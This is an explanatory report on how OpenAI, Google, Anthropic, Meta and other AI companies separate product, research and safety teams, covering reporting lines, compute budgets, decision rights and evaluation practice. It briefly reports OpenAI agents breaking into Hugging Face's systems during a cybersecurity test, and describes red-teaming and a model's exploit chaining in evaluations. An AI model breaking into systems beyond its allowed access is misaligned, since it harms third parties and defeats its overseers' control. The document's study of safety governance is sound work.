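# How AI companies separate product teams from research and safety teams

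## What product, research and safety teams do, and what separating them means

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous collections of text, images and code. They sell access to these models through chat applications, coding tools and programming interfaces. Most of their technical staff belong to one of three groups. The product organisation builds, serves, sells and supports what customers use. The research organisation designs and trains new models. Safety staff, a smaller and more scattered group, study the harm a model could do and try to limit it.

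These groups cannot work apart for long because they all work on the same model, and its safety cannot be built separately from its abilities the way a car's brakes can be built separately from its engine. For example, training that makes a model better at writing code can also make it better at breaking into computers. Technology companies have a saying, "you ship your org chart", which means that a company's internal structure shows up in its products. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay that draws on conversations with leaders at the main laboratories, applies the saying to model training. Companies often redraw the lines between these teams. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

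### One model's path through a company

In pre-training, engineers train a model on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The pre-training team then hands over a base model, which can continue whatever a user types but follows instructions badly. A company makes only a few pre-training runs a year, so anyone with an improvement has to get it ready in time for the next one. According to Interconnects, the small group that chooses the final design and data seems impossible to enlarge, while teams that gather data or write tests can grow easily. Managers can judge pre-training by the model's later benchmark scores and by a fairly clear measure, how accurately it predicts text outside its training data.

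The post-training team turns the base model into something a customer would pay for. It shows the model examples of good answers, rewards it for solving problems (a method called reinforcement learning) and tests the result repeatedly. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026), which describes this process at a Swiss supercomputing centre, lists the steps as data preparation, fine-tuning, alignment, safety validation and optimisation for release. Even a modest project takes months. For Tülu 3, an open model from the non-profit institute Ai2, the team evaluated about 1,000 saved models, including some from competitors, between July and November 2024. It aimed at only about ten target tests, while frontier laboratories aim at hundreds.

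Research and product work already overlap in post-training. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* describes a team that sits in research but prepares models for ChatGPT and for the interface that outside developers use. Another OpenAI advertisement, *Researcher, Agent Post-Training*, asks staff to decide with partner teams which changes are ready for a major training run, write tests of whether a model is ready to ship, and feed lessons from product usage back into training. Post-training staff therefore measure their work by both benchmark gains and the model's behaviour with real users, and these can conflict. Raffel's *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* caricatures them as believing that enough post-training can rescue any base model, and the pre-training camp as trusting in better data.

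Research staff then run most of the tests of how capable the model is. Frontier risk evaluators test for abilities that could cause catastrophic harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Red-teamers try to get past the model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role play and repeated questioning. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* points out that much of this testing stays inside the companies that build the models.

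OpenAI's tests of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 are an example of this work. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The evaluators worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Experts then had the model attack a hardened browser, and it chained together attacks that ran commands on the host computer, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

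A test that finds no risk is weaker evidence than a finding like that one. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff treat a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or techniques may draw out more later. This makes evaluators hard to manage. The natural way to measure their work is by the risks they find, but a quarter without findings can mean either a safe model or a weak test, and every finding takes up another team's time.

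A company's employees often use a model before customers do, so safety work starts well before launch. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Staff contain the model in sealed test environments during research, check its alignment and watch it closely during internal use, and guard against misuse at scale after release. OpenAI had seen the need for this in July 2026, when its agents, models that act through software tools with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cybersecurity test. By late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was arguing that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put a safety check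 in the middle of the research organisation's schedule.

OpenAI's release decisions draw on two reports, one on the model's dangerous abilities and one on the safeguards against them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from several departments, reviews both and recommends whether to go ahead. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. Leadership's decision is the only step in this process where the same few people answer for revenue, the launch date and any harm that follows. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that auditors check afterwards whether a company released a model despite documented, unresolved safety concerns, which works only if staff wrote their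 concerns down.

The product organisation takes the approved model to customers. Its engineers connect the model to applications and keep it running, and its managers set prices and handle complaints. Companies usually judge its work by revenue and usage. Interconnects considers the product side easy to enlarge because much of its work does not depend on how the research staff build the model. The group of engineers who build training tools is harder to enlarge, since their tools have to suit the next model and only the researchers can tell them what it will need.

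Monitoring for misuse begins as soon as customers start using a model. OpenAI (2025) explained before that year's AI summit in Paris that its platform safety teams write the usage policies, watch how people use the models, take action against those who break the rules and pass the lessons to safety teams upstream. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists evidence that such teams can use, including data on how developers have built a model into their products, data on how people use those products, and incident reports. Managers who count the misuse a team stops also have to count the honest customers it blocks by mistake. OpenAI considers some dangers, such as influence operations that manipulate public opinion, easier to handle at this stage than in tests before launch. If further post-training materially changes what a released model can do, the company may have to reassess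 the risk and update its report.

### Safety staff do several different jobs

Alignment researchers try to make models reliably do what their developers and users intend. They need saved versions of the model from partway through training, the training data and a lot of computing power. For Astra, the alignment work ranged from changes in pre-training to more careful grading during reinforcement learning, none of which can be done from outside the training process. Some of their projects also take years. Interconnects recommends keeping long-term research in the research organisation but separate from the teams that build the next model, because those teams plan one or two models ahead and would otherwise crowd it out.

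Frontier risk evaluators need something close to the finished model, preferably with its safeguards off, and enough time to test it before launch. They also need to report their findings to someone with the power to act on them. In 2023 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave this work to a Preparedness team, which was to send regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which the company disputes.

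Safeguards teams deal with misuse of products already in use. They need live usage data, the ability to block requests and accounts, and product engineers to build their tools. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering that also influences training. According to an Anthropic job advertisement, the team's software engineers write systems that detect unwanted behaviour, sometimes act on it automatically, and pass cases to human analysts. The analyst job described in Anthropic's *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse* covers trafficking, sextortion and harassment, and is more like investigating fraud at a bank than doing machine-learning research.

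Responsibility teams usually handle harms short of catastrophe, such as bias, privacy breaches or offensive output. They write rules for what a model or product may do and check launches against those rules, so they need early notice of what the product organisation plans to launch.

A company can therefore put its alignment researchers in research and its safeguards team in the product organisation without contradicting itself. People arguing about "where safety sits" misunderstand each other when one side means alignment research and the other means enforcement.

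### Five things a company can separate

Companies have two standard ways of grouping people. In a functional organisation, people with the same skill share a manager, so all researchers work under a head of research and all salespeople under a head of sales. In a product-based organisation, each product has its own head, who manages the engineers, researchers and salespeople for that product. Neither structure determines how independent a safety team is, which depends on five things.

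A team's reporting line is the chain of managers above it, up to the chief executive or the board. It determines who hears bad news first and who can tell an employee to drop a subject. Advocates of an independent reporting line for safety teams, including those who borrow the "three lines of defence" model from banking, begin their argument with these effects.

A team's budget covers money, staff positions and, most importantly in this industry, computing power. Training projects are usually short of chips. If a safety team has its own director but must ask the head of research for chips, it will run only the tests that the head of research is willing to provide chips for.

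Decision rights are the recognised authority to make or block a decision. They vary in strength, from the right to advise to the right to demand a second look at a decision, delay it or forbid it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. This gives the trust the right to demand a second look.

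Access to models and training data varies just as widely, partly for good reasons. Companies guard unreleased models against theft, and OpenAI limits access to authorised staff. The four outside groups that agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models from within have no managers at the company, but their access is still limited. They receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including saved models, source code and training data, according to the company's statement in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI can withhold information from one of them, Apollo Research, on grounds of security or intellectual property, and another, Transluce, sees only what the company has approved in advance, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected. METR, also one of the four, had asked in October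 for access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Apollo also depends on OpenAI for the computing power to run its tests, under terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Pay and promotion are the least visible of the five. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Researcher* (2026), an advertisement for a post-training job, listed a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 plus company shares and, for eligible staff, performance bonuses. Shares tie employees' wealth to the company's value whichever team they are on. Bonuses and promotions depend on a particular manager's opinion, so a safety employee whose manager is also responsible for the launch date has a reason to understate findings.

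A company can change one of these without changing the other four. For example, it could move its evaluators under the general counsel while the head of research kept control of their chips, access and bonuses. The evaluators' daily work would then change little, even though the organisation chart looked quite different.

### An invented example: ten days before launch

The company, model and numbers in this example are invented. A company plans to launch a model on the 20th of the month. On the 10th, an evaluator gives the model a new set of software tools, and in 3 of 20 attempts the model breaks into a simulated control system for a water plant. Earlier tests, with fewer tools, had found nothing. The post-training team could train the model to refuse such requests, but that would take three weeks. The safeguards team could build a filter in eight days, but it would also block some honest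 security engineers. Or the company could launch on time without the tools. In each version below, the head of the evaluator's group also controls the evaluator's budget and bonus.

(a) Safety staff are part of the research division. The evaluator tells the post-training team, which has the training data and reproduces the result that afternoon. The head of research knows by evening. Product managers may hear some days later, once the researchers are satisfied that the result is real. The head of research can order the retraining and hold the model back, but that takes chips and people from the next model, on which the head of research's own reputation depends. The delay also falls on the salespeople who promised customers a date, and they have no say in it. The weakness of this arrangement is that the people who decide whether 3 in 20 is enough to worry about also built the model.

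(b) Safety staff sit in the product organisation. The head of product learns of the finding the same day, and the legal and support staff soon after. None of them can retrain a model, but they can build the filter, remove the tools or limit the launch to customers they have vetted, so they discuss those remedies. The delay directly reduces the head of product's revenue in a quarter that may decide a bonus, while the researchers lose almost nothing. The finding may reach the researchers as one more request in a queue, and if they let it wait, the same ability is likely to turn up in the next model.

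(c) Safety staff have an independent reporting line. The evaluator tells a chief risk officer, who tells the chief executive and perhaps the board within a day. The people who built the model may hear of the result from above and dispute it at first, and an evaluator without the training data will struggle to explain why the model can do this. If the chief risk officer has a veto, the launch stops. If the officer can only advise, the chief executive decides. Either way, other people have to fix the model. Only research and product bear the delay, so the evaluator can report an awkward result without fear of losing a bonus, but a false alarm also has little consequence for the person who raises it.

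Other dimensions of separation, such as authority and access to chips, can matter more than the reporting line. An evaluator inside research with a written right to halt a launch has more power than an independent one who can only advise. An independent evaluator without chips might never have run the test with the new tools.

Ten days is a plausible interval. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* relayed reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. The company's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". In the July 2026 memo that moved the safety teams, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that release cycles had "come down greatly".

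With Astra, OpenAI had more warning. Its staff suspected early that the model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, at which the company's rules require safeguards during development as well as before release. They confirmed that it had on September 1, 2026. By then the safety teams reported to the head of research, much as in version (a). The disruption still spread across the company and beyond it. Researchers lost two weeks of certain training runs after the Hugging Face breach and waited longer for some of the largest, the launch slipped, and OpenAI warned customers that extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work. Only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first. The case is only weak evidence for keeping safety staff in research, because so soon after the breach OpenAI had strong reasons for caution however its teams were organised.

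## How the main companies divide product from research

When the heads of two teams disagree, the lowest-level manager they both report to is the first person who can settle the matter with an order. Product and research may disagree over whether to use chips to answer customers' questions or to train the next model, and whether engineers should fix the current application or work on a later one. If the two heads share a manager one level up, that person hears of a conflict while it is small. If the only manager they share is the chief executive of a company with thousands of employees, most conflicts never reach the chief executive, and the two sides have to bargain.

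The main AI companies differ a good deal in the level of management at which product and research report to the same person, and that level changes over time. Between January and November 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alibaba all changed who ran their AI products, their AI research or both.

### OpenAI

OpenAI was mainly a research laboratory until it released ChatGPT in late 2022 and gained hundreds of millions of users. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, made Mark Chen chief research officer with instructions to "tightly integrate research and product development", according to OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took charge of the business and daily operations.

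Six weeks later Altman separated products from research more firmly. In a message to staff that OpenAI (2025) published on May 7, he announced that Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, would become chief executive of a new division called Applications. Fortune (2025) reported that the division would hold all of the company's products and business operations. Research, Compute (the chips and data centres) and Safety Systems would continue to report to Altman. He explained that products, infrastructure and research had each grown enough to be a large company. That August, in remarks from a Verge article that techyes reposted, he said, "I can't run four companies." According to the article, Chen, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the head of safety and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who then oversaw its large computing projects, were expected to report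 to Altman. Lightcap was expected to report to Simo.

OpenAI had "essentially split its organization in two", wrote Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI puts a spotlight*. Simo ran much of the core business while Altman concentrated on research and computing power. In less than a year the product side put advertising into ChatGPT, launched ChatGPT Health and began work on a "super-app" that would gather OpenAI's tools in one place. Simo's title changed to chief executive of AGI deployment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks.)

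This arrangement ended in April 2026, when Simo went on medical leave. Brockman took over products, and the heads of finance, revenue and strategy divided the rest of the job. In May, a memo from Brockman made his role official and outlined a plan to combine ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API for outside developers in a single platform for agents. According to tokenfeed's summary of The Verge's report on the memo, Brockman had four groups under him, including an infrastructure group led by Vijaye Raji. Researchers who had dealt with separate ChatGPT, Codex and API teams now dealt with one product leader.

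Simo gave up the full-time job on July 9 and became a part-time adviser. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report on an internal memo that divided Simo's duties among Brockman, chief financial officer Sarah Friar and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. OpenAI did not plan to appoint a successor, PYMNTS reported, and Brockman kept the ChatGPT business. In the same week, Chen's research organisation took in the safety teams.

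The product side kept losing leaders. In April the head of the Sora video app, the head of OpenAI for Science and the technology chief for business applications announced they were leaving. The head of enterprise sales left in June and Lightcap in August (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). That month Brockman called Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, to tell her that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. By then Brockman ran products and nearly all commercial operations, and answered only to Altman. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post based on The Verge's reporting, interprets this as a deliberate change from a research laboratory into an operating company run by one person, ahead of a stock-market listing. That may be right, but two of the openings Brockman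 filled came from one colleague's illness and another's dismissal after eight months, so it is hard to tell whether the change was planned or he was filling vacancies as they arose.

OpenAI also closed or shrank units that combined a research programme with a product. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, counted at least 11 departures of executives and project heads between April and mid-July. It linked them to cuts in video generation, hardware and AI for science as the company put its resources into selling to businesses.

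Robotics followed in November 2026, when OpenAI broke up the team it had built in 2024 after closing an earlier one in 2020. The robotics researchers joined the main research team under Chen, while the applied robotics and hardware engineers went to the Applied organisation, the product side under Brockman, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). The company explained that its researchers had expected at the start of the year to build robot control on video models such as Sora, but then found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could be applied to robots directly. It was also under pressure to cut costs, with operating losses that reportedly reached $10.9 billion in a single quarter. The researchers and engineers who had worked in one team now have no common manager below Altman.

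Most of these people still held their posts late in the year. In November OpenAI hired Cat Wu from Anthropic to lead product management for its Core Products group, under Tibo Sottiaux. Wu was to work with Nick Turley on enterprise products and Ashley Alexander on consumer products, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Poaches Anthropic’s Claude Code Product Leader Cat Wu*. In research, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* describes a message in which Chen told staff not to ask the company's models cryptography questions. Pachocki was still chief scientist on November 22, when he called for industry-wide limits on AI development, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported. Altman is the only manager above both Brockman and Chen. Everyday contact between product and research happens much lower down, in groups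 such as the post-training team.

### Google

Google moved its chatbot into its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Chief executive Sundar Pichai created the laboratory in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, by merging Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain had begun inside the company in California in 2011, and DeepMind was a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. Pichai put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge.

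That merger combined research teams, while the people who built Google's chatbot, first called Bard and then Gemini, stayed in the part of the company that ran Search. In October 2024 Pichai moved the Gemini app team into DeepMind, and in early 2025 the teams that serve outside developers followed. From then on, the people who trained the Gemini models and the people who turned them into a consumer app both answered to Hassabis, who reported to Pichai. Josh Woodward took over the app in April 2025.

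On August 5, 2026, Pichai changed the unit's leadership. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, became its senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He was put in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to the staff messages in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to run Alphabet's drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day to start a company that will automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Alphabet is a founding investor in Dean's company and will supply it with cloud computing.

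Nobody succeeded Hassabis as chief executive of the unit. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that three anonymous DeepMind engineers saw this as a sign that the laboratory was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. A Google spokesperson denied the shift and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

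Three unnamed engineers are a small sample, and all of them spoke in the week of an upsetting announcement. But Hassabis's own message to staff supports one engineer's claim that Google had been moving reporting lines away from him for some time. In it, he described the Gemini models as being in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". So who ran Gemini day to day may have changed less in August than the titles suggest.

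Influence at Google also comes from outside the formal reporting structure. Co-founder Sergey Brin holds none of these posts, but in April 2026 he told hundreds of employees at a town hall that DeepMind had to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). By August, Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed launch targets in June and July.

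DeepMind runs only some of Google's AI products. Search shows Gemini's answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Google Cloud sells Gemini to businesses, but the heads of both divisions work outside DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu can settle a dispute between the model developers and the Gemini app, while one between the model developers and Search has to go to Pichai.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's notable division is between two product groups, Labs and the main product organisation. Labs, which Anthropic expanded in January 2026, builds experimental products around the newest abilities of the company's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Labs*, staff experiment with the newest model, give unpolished versions of products to early users, and hand whatever catches on to the main product organisation to make reliable. The company's best example is Claude Code, its programming tool, which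 went from a research preview to a billion-dollar product in six months.

Claude Code also shows how easily a tool can move from research to product. Wu recalled that it was a small internal tool when she first tried it, about two years before she left Anthropic in October 2026. She used it to build a reinforcement-learning environment, which is software for training models, and was impressed enough to join the team. She later ran product for Claude Code and for Cowork, an assistant that organises files and drafts documents. The first users of an AI company's product may be the people who train its models, so it is hard to say when the tool stopped being research.

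Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, gave up his post as Anthropic's chief product officer to build products in Labs with Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Ami Vora, who had joined a few weeks earlier and had spent 15 years at Meta, took over the product organisation and works with Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer. Patil, a specialist in running very large services, came from the payments company Stripe in October 2025 and is responsible for keeping Claude running for customers. He replaced co-founder Sam McCandlish, who became chief architect and works on training models. Patil was still in the post after Anthropic published its stock-market filing on October 26, 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

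Observer's April 2026 profile of Anthropic's leadership credits the company's Labs unit with the decision to withhold Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general release. It also reports that Krieger and Mann oversee the model's limited rollout. Anthropic's announcement describes Labs as an incubator for products and doesn't mention any such authority, so the claim needs better support than a profile.

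Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, is the closest Anthropic has to a head of research. His duties cover technical research, model evaluation and risk reduction, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). McCandlish handles training, and another co-founder, Tom Brown, runs the computing infrastructure.

Unusually, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had only one direct report in June 2026, his chief of staff. Every other senior leader reported to his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, according to MEXC's *Dario Amodei only has 1 direct report, his chief of staff* (2026), a reposted Fortune article. On paper, then, Daniela Amodei can settle any disagreement between Vora and Kaplan. But Dario Amodei handles vision, strategy, research and policy, while Daniela Amodei handles daily operations and the commercial side, according to The AI Corner's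 *The Face Behind Anthropic's Success*, which relayed an earlier Fortune feature. Researchers therefore report up to the president, while the chief executive has the final say on what to research. This can work between two people who trust each other, but it would be harder to hand on to successors, and a company preparing to go public will have to think about them.

The company's size adds to the president's workload. Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025 and about 3,000 by May 2026. That month, The Information's organisation chart *Anthropic* listed 64 people with power at the company, including its directors and the members of its outside trust.

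### Meta

Meta has tried more arrangements than the other companies. In 2013, when it was still called Facebook, it set up the laboratory now known as FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. FAIR published its work openly, and a separate applied group built useful results into the company's apps.

ChatGPT made the distance between Meta's researchers and its product teams look like a disadvantage. In February 2023 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg created a generative AI product group under Ahmad Al-Dahle, who reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox. FAIR researchers had just released the first of the Llama language models, but the product group took over later versions. In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR under Cox as well, so for a time Cox oversaw both Meta's long-term research and its AI product development.

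By May 2025 Meta had split its generative AI group into two teams, one building the Meta AI assistant and other products and the other developing the Llama models. About a month later, on June 30, Zuckerberg combined FAIR, the model developers and the AI product teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs. He chose Alexandr Wang to lead it. Wang had founded the data company Scale AI, in which Meta had just bought a 49% stake.

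In August 2025 Wang divided the new organisation into four parts. A small group called TBD Lab trains the largest models. FAIR, under Rob Fergus, does longer-term research. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, led products and applied research, and Aparna Ramani led infrastructure. Shengjia Zhao, who had come from OpenAI, was chief scientist. Wang wanted TBD Lab to use FAIR's ideas in its training runs.

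In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure but spared TBD Lab, which showed that the lab ranked above the other three parts. LeCun announced his departure the following month. In March 2026 Meta added an applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, who reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. This put some of the work of supporting and applying models outside Wang's organisation.

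Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp have their own product heads, as Search does at Google. In August 2025, Wang could decide matters involving both Meta's AI assistant and its models, but anything that involved how Instagram ranks posts had to go to Zuckerberg.

### Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence, ByteDance and Alibaba

Microsoft first put product and research under one manager, then separated them. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to run a new division, Microsoft AI. He oversaw the consumer version of the Copilot assistant, the search engine Bing, the browser Edge and a research staff whose chief scientist was Karén Simonyan. Most of the models behind these products came from OpenAI, so the research staff mattered less to the products than they would have at Google. In November 2025 Suleyman formed a superintelligence team to build Microsoft's own advanced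 models. In March 2026 chief executive Satya Nadella gave Copilot, for both consumers and businesses, to Jacob Andreou and left Suleyman to concentrate on models. Both men report to Nadella, who is now the shared manager of product and research, one level above Suleyman. Less than two years earlier, Google had moved its shared manager down a level.

Safe Superintelligence has no products to separate from its research. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that it would do nothing else until then. Gross left for Meta in mid-2025, and Sutskever then became chief executive and Levy president. The plan depends on investors being willing to wait. In November 2025 Sutskever said it might change, because people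 may need to see powerful AI in use to understand it.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has one of the clearest divisions. A group called Seed develops its models, and another called Flow, which the company set up in late 2023, builds the applications that use them, including Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. In February 2025 ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, to lead basic research at Seed, and he soon headed the whole group. Alex Zhu, who co-founded the video app that became part of TikTok, ran Flow. Both reported to the chief executive, Liang Rubo. This structure resembles the one OpenAI had after May 2025, but ByteDance adopted it more than a year earlier.

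Alibaba's Qwen models, among the most widely used open models in the world, came from a team in Tongyi Lab, part of the company's cloud business. Lin Junyang, the team's technical lead, announced his resignation in early March 2026. Reports in the Chinese press linked it to a plan to divide the team by stage of work, with pre-training and post-training under different leaders. Lin had favoured one group that worked on a model from start to finish. Chief executive Eddie Wu accepted the resignation and later that month created a business group called Alibaba Token Hub, which he runs himself. It holds Tongyi Lab, the service that sells access to models, and the units that build the consumer Qwen app and a workplace assistant. Zhou Jingren led the laboratory and Wu Jia the consumer app. Alibaba's researchers and app developers are therefore in the same group, but because Eddie Wu heads it, the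 chief executive still decides between them.

### Product heads, research heads and the managers they share

| Company | Product head | Research head | Lowest manager they share | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | Mark Chen, with Jakub Pachocki as chief scientist | Sam Altman, chief executive | November 2026 |
| Google | Josh Woodward for the Gemini app; other heads for Search and Cloud | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Kavukcuoglu for the Gemini app; Sundar Pichai, chief executive, for Search and Cloud | August 2026 |
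| Anthropic | Ami Vora; Mike Krieger and Ben Mann for experimental products | Jared Kaplan, with Sam McCandlish for model training | Daniela Amodei, president | June 2026 |
| Meta | Nat Friedman for AI products; other heads for the social apps | Shengjia Zhao, with Rob Fergus at FAIR | Alexandr Wang for AI products; Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive, for the social apps | August 2025 |
| Microsoft | Jacob Andreou for Copilot | Mustafa Suleyman | Satya Nadella, chief executive | March 2026 |
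| Safe Superintelligence | None | Ilya Sutskever | Not applicable | July 2025 |
| ByteDance | Alex Zhu (Flow) | Wu Yonghui (Seed) | Liang Rubo, chief executive | 2025 |
| Alibaba | Wu Jia for the Qwen app | Zhou Jingren | Eddie Wu, chief executive | March 2026 |

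## Where the companies have put their safety teams

OpenAI had at least five named safety teams between 2023 and 2026. It closed three and put another under its head of research. A newspaper reported that it broke up a fifth, which OpenAI disputes. Google moved one group of safety staff closer to its model builders in 2024 and another further from them in 2026. Companies usually announce these reorganizations as changes of manager, so outsiders know much more about reporting lines than about the teams' computing power, access or pay.

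### OpenAI's three teams and the 20% pledge

Until 2023 a trust and safety division dealt with most misuse of OpenAI's products. Its head, Dave Willner, stepped down that July. By December the company had stopped looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a news item based on The Information's reporting. Safety Systems was to make current models safe to deploy, and Preparedness was to assess new models for catastrophic risks. Superalignment worked on how people could control an AI smarter than they are. OpenAI had announced Superalignment in July and Preparedness in October, so the main effect of the December change was that no one person ran all the safety work any more.

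OpenAI started its Superalignment team with an unusual promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which was part of the research organisation.

The wording of the promise gave OpenAI a lot of leeway. "To date" based the amount on the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If it had 100,000 chips then and a million three years later (both numbers are invented), the promised 20,000 chips would fall from 20% of its computing power to 2%. "Over four years" set no pace, so OpenAI could have held back most of the chips until 2026 and still claimed to be on schedule.

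In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that it never came close to the promised 20%. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. In August 2024 Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the whole company. Under that version, the chips that Safety Systems used to teach ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests would also count, and closing Superalignment would not have broken the promise.

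Outsiders cannot check either account without figures for each team's chip use. But OpenAI probably did not keep its original pledge. By August 2024 it had already closed the team, ten months into a four-year commitment, and Kahn's sources described specific refusals.

### Three closures at OpenAI

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, the week both its leaders resigned. WIRED broke the news, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. The closure became famous because Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, complained that the company put products ahead of safety, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) also reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI said it wanted to spread the work through its research teams. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took charge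 of alignment research, then left for Anthropic that August. The researchers who stayed remained in the research organisation, but they no longer had a team of their own, with its own leaders and a claim on chips.

AGI Readiness, a smaller group, advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI reassigned its members to other teams. One of them, who had worked on tests for dangerous abilities and on rules for AI agents, soon left too, expecting to do more good outside the company.

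Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained that August. This is one former employee's estimate, made before AGI Readiness closed, and it depends on whom he counted. But losing roughly half the group within a year would still be a bigger cut than in most reorganisations.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, about 14 people, shaped how the company's models talk and tried to make them flatter users less. In September 2025 OpenAI moved the team into post-training to bring its work closer to the development of the main models. The company applied the same reasoning to the rest of its safety staff the following summer.

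The third team to close was OpenAI's Mission Alignment, in February 2026. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that the company had given its members other roles and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". A spokesperson called the change routine. When Altman appointed Achiam in September 2024, he asked for work across the company on whether its plans and culture served its mission. The closure therefore probably ended little technical research, although the team's name suggests alignment research and Ropek cites a company description about keeping AI systems safe and in line with human values. It did remove a group whose job was to look at the whole company. Achiam had left OpenAI by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

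### OpenAI's safety teams under the head of research

After the reorganisation of May 2025, Safety Systems reported directly to Altman. Its head was Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024. In July 2026 Heidecke told staff he was leaving, and Mark Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese in a memo reported by WIRED. Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

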